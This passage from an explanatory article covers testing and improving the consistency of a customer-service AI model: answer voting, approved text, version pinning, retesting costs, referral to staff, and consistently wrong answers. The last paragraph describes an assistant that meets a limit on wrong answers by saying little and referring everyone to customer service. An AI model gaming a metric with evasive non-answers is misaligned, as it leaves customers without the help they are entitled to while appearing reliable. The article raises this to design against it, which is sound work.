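Voting on paragraphs also requires a reliable way to recognize answers that mean the same thing. Suppose 60 percent of answers are right but are split among six phrasings with 10 percent each, while 25 percent share one wrong phrasing. A program that compares exact text would pick the wrong answer.

Staff can write one approved answer for each important issue and have the assistant show it word for word. This removes all variation from the answer, including differences between versions and runs. The assistant still has to recognize which issue a question is about, and unusual wording can lead it to show the wrong text. Its choice of text is easier to test than free text because every message has a definite right choice. Approved text also suits the heater question, where staff can use it to tell every owner of a recalled model to stop using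 the heater.

Many providers let a company pin a model version by requesting a particular dated release. Pinning removes the variance components for version only until the provider retires the release, and the software around the model may still change. It also preserves the release's errors. Pinning is most useful for giving the company time to test the next version before its own customers use it.

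Retesting an agent after an update shows whether the old reliability figure still applies, and the company can hold back an update that fails. Retesting does not reduce any variance component. The company can reuse its labeled questions, and the calls are cheap. At the prices and answer lengths Mouzouni assumed for GPT-4.1, 3,000 answers on each of forty issues would cost about $310, although newer models and long system prompts can cost much more. Writing enough different questions and checking the answers takes far more effort than collecting the answers.

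**Referral to a person.** The company can send all questions on certain issues to staff, such as issues where its policy is unclear. It can also have the assistant produce five answers in the background and refer the customer to staff whenever the answers disagree. If each answer independently has a 90 percent chance of being the usual one, all five agree 59 percent of the time, so staff would receive 41 percent of the questions on that issue. At 99 percent, they would receive 5 percent. If all five answers are generated from the customer's wording, the check won't detect whether rewording the question would change the answer.

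Staff also vary in their answers, as the test calls to the Canada Revenue Agency showed. Referring a case to them helps only if they have the authority to decide it and a record of earlier decisions.

### Consistently wrong answers and useful differences

A consistency requirement is not enough, because an assistant can meet it by always being wrong. That is worse than being wrong some of the time, since it misleads everyone who asks. The trials should therefore compare each answer with the written policy instead of with the assistant's usual answer, so that a contradiction of the policy counts whether it happens once or every time. Consistent errors are easier to fix, however, because a small test can find them and a single correction may fix them all. An error that appears in one answer in a thousand is much harder to find and to trace to a cause.

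If an organization has no written policy on a question, a high consistency figure shows only that the model tends to answer it the same way. The organization shouldn't adopt that answer as its position just because it is stable.

A second objection is that good answers ought to vary. A worried customer may need more explanation than a lawyer, and a customer with a receipt may have more rights than one without. Testers can allow for both by holding the facts constant and scoring only what the answer commits the company to. They should also include pairs of questions that differ in one relevant fact, to check that the answer changes with it.

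An assistant can most easily meet a strict limit on wrong answers by saying very little. If it tells everyone to contact customer service, it never contradicts itself or the policy. The company should therefore set a minimum number of questions that the assistant must answer definitely, as well as a maximum number that it may get wrong.
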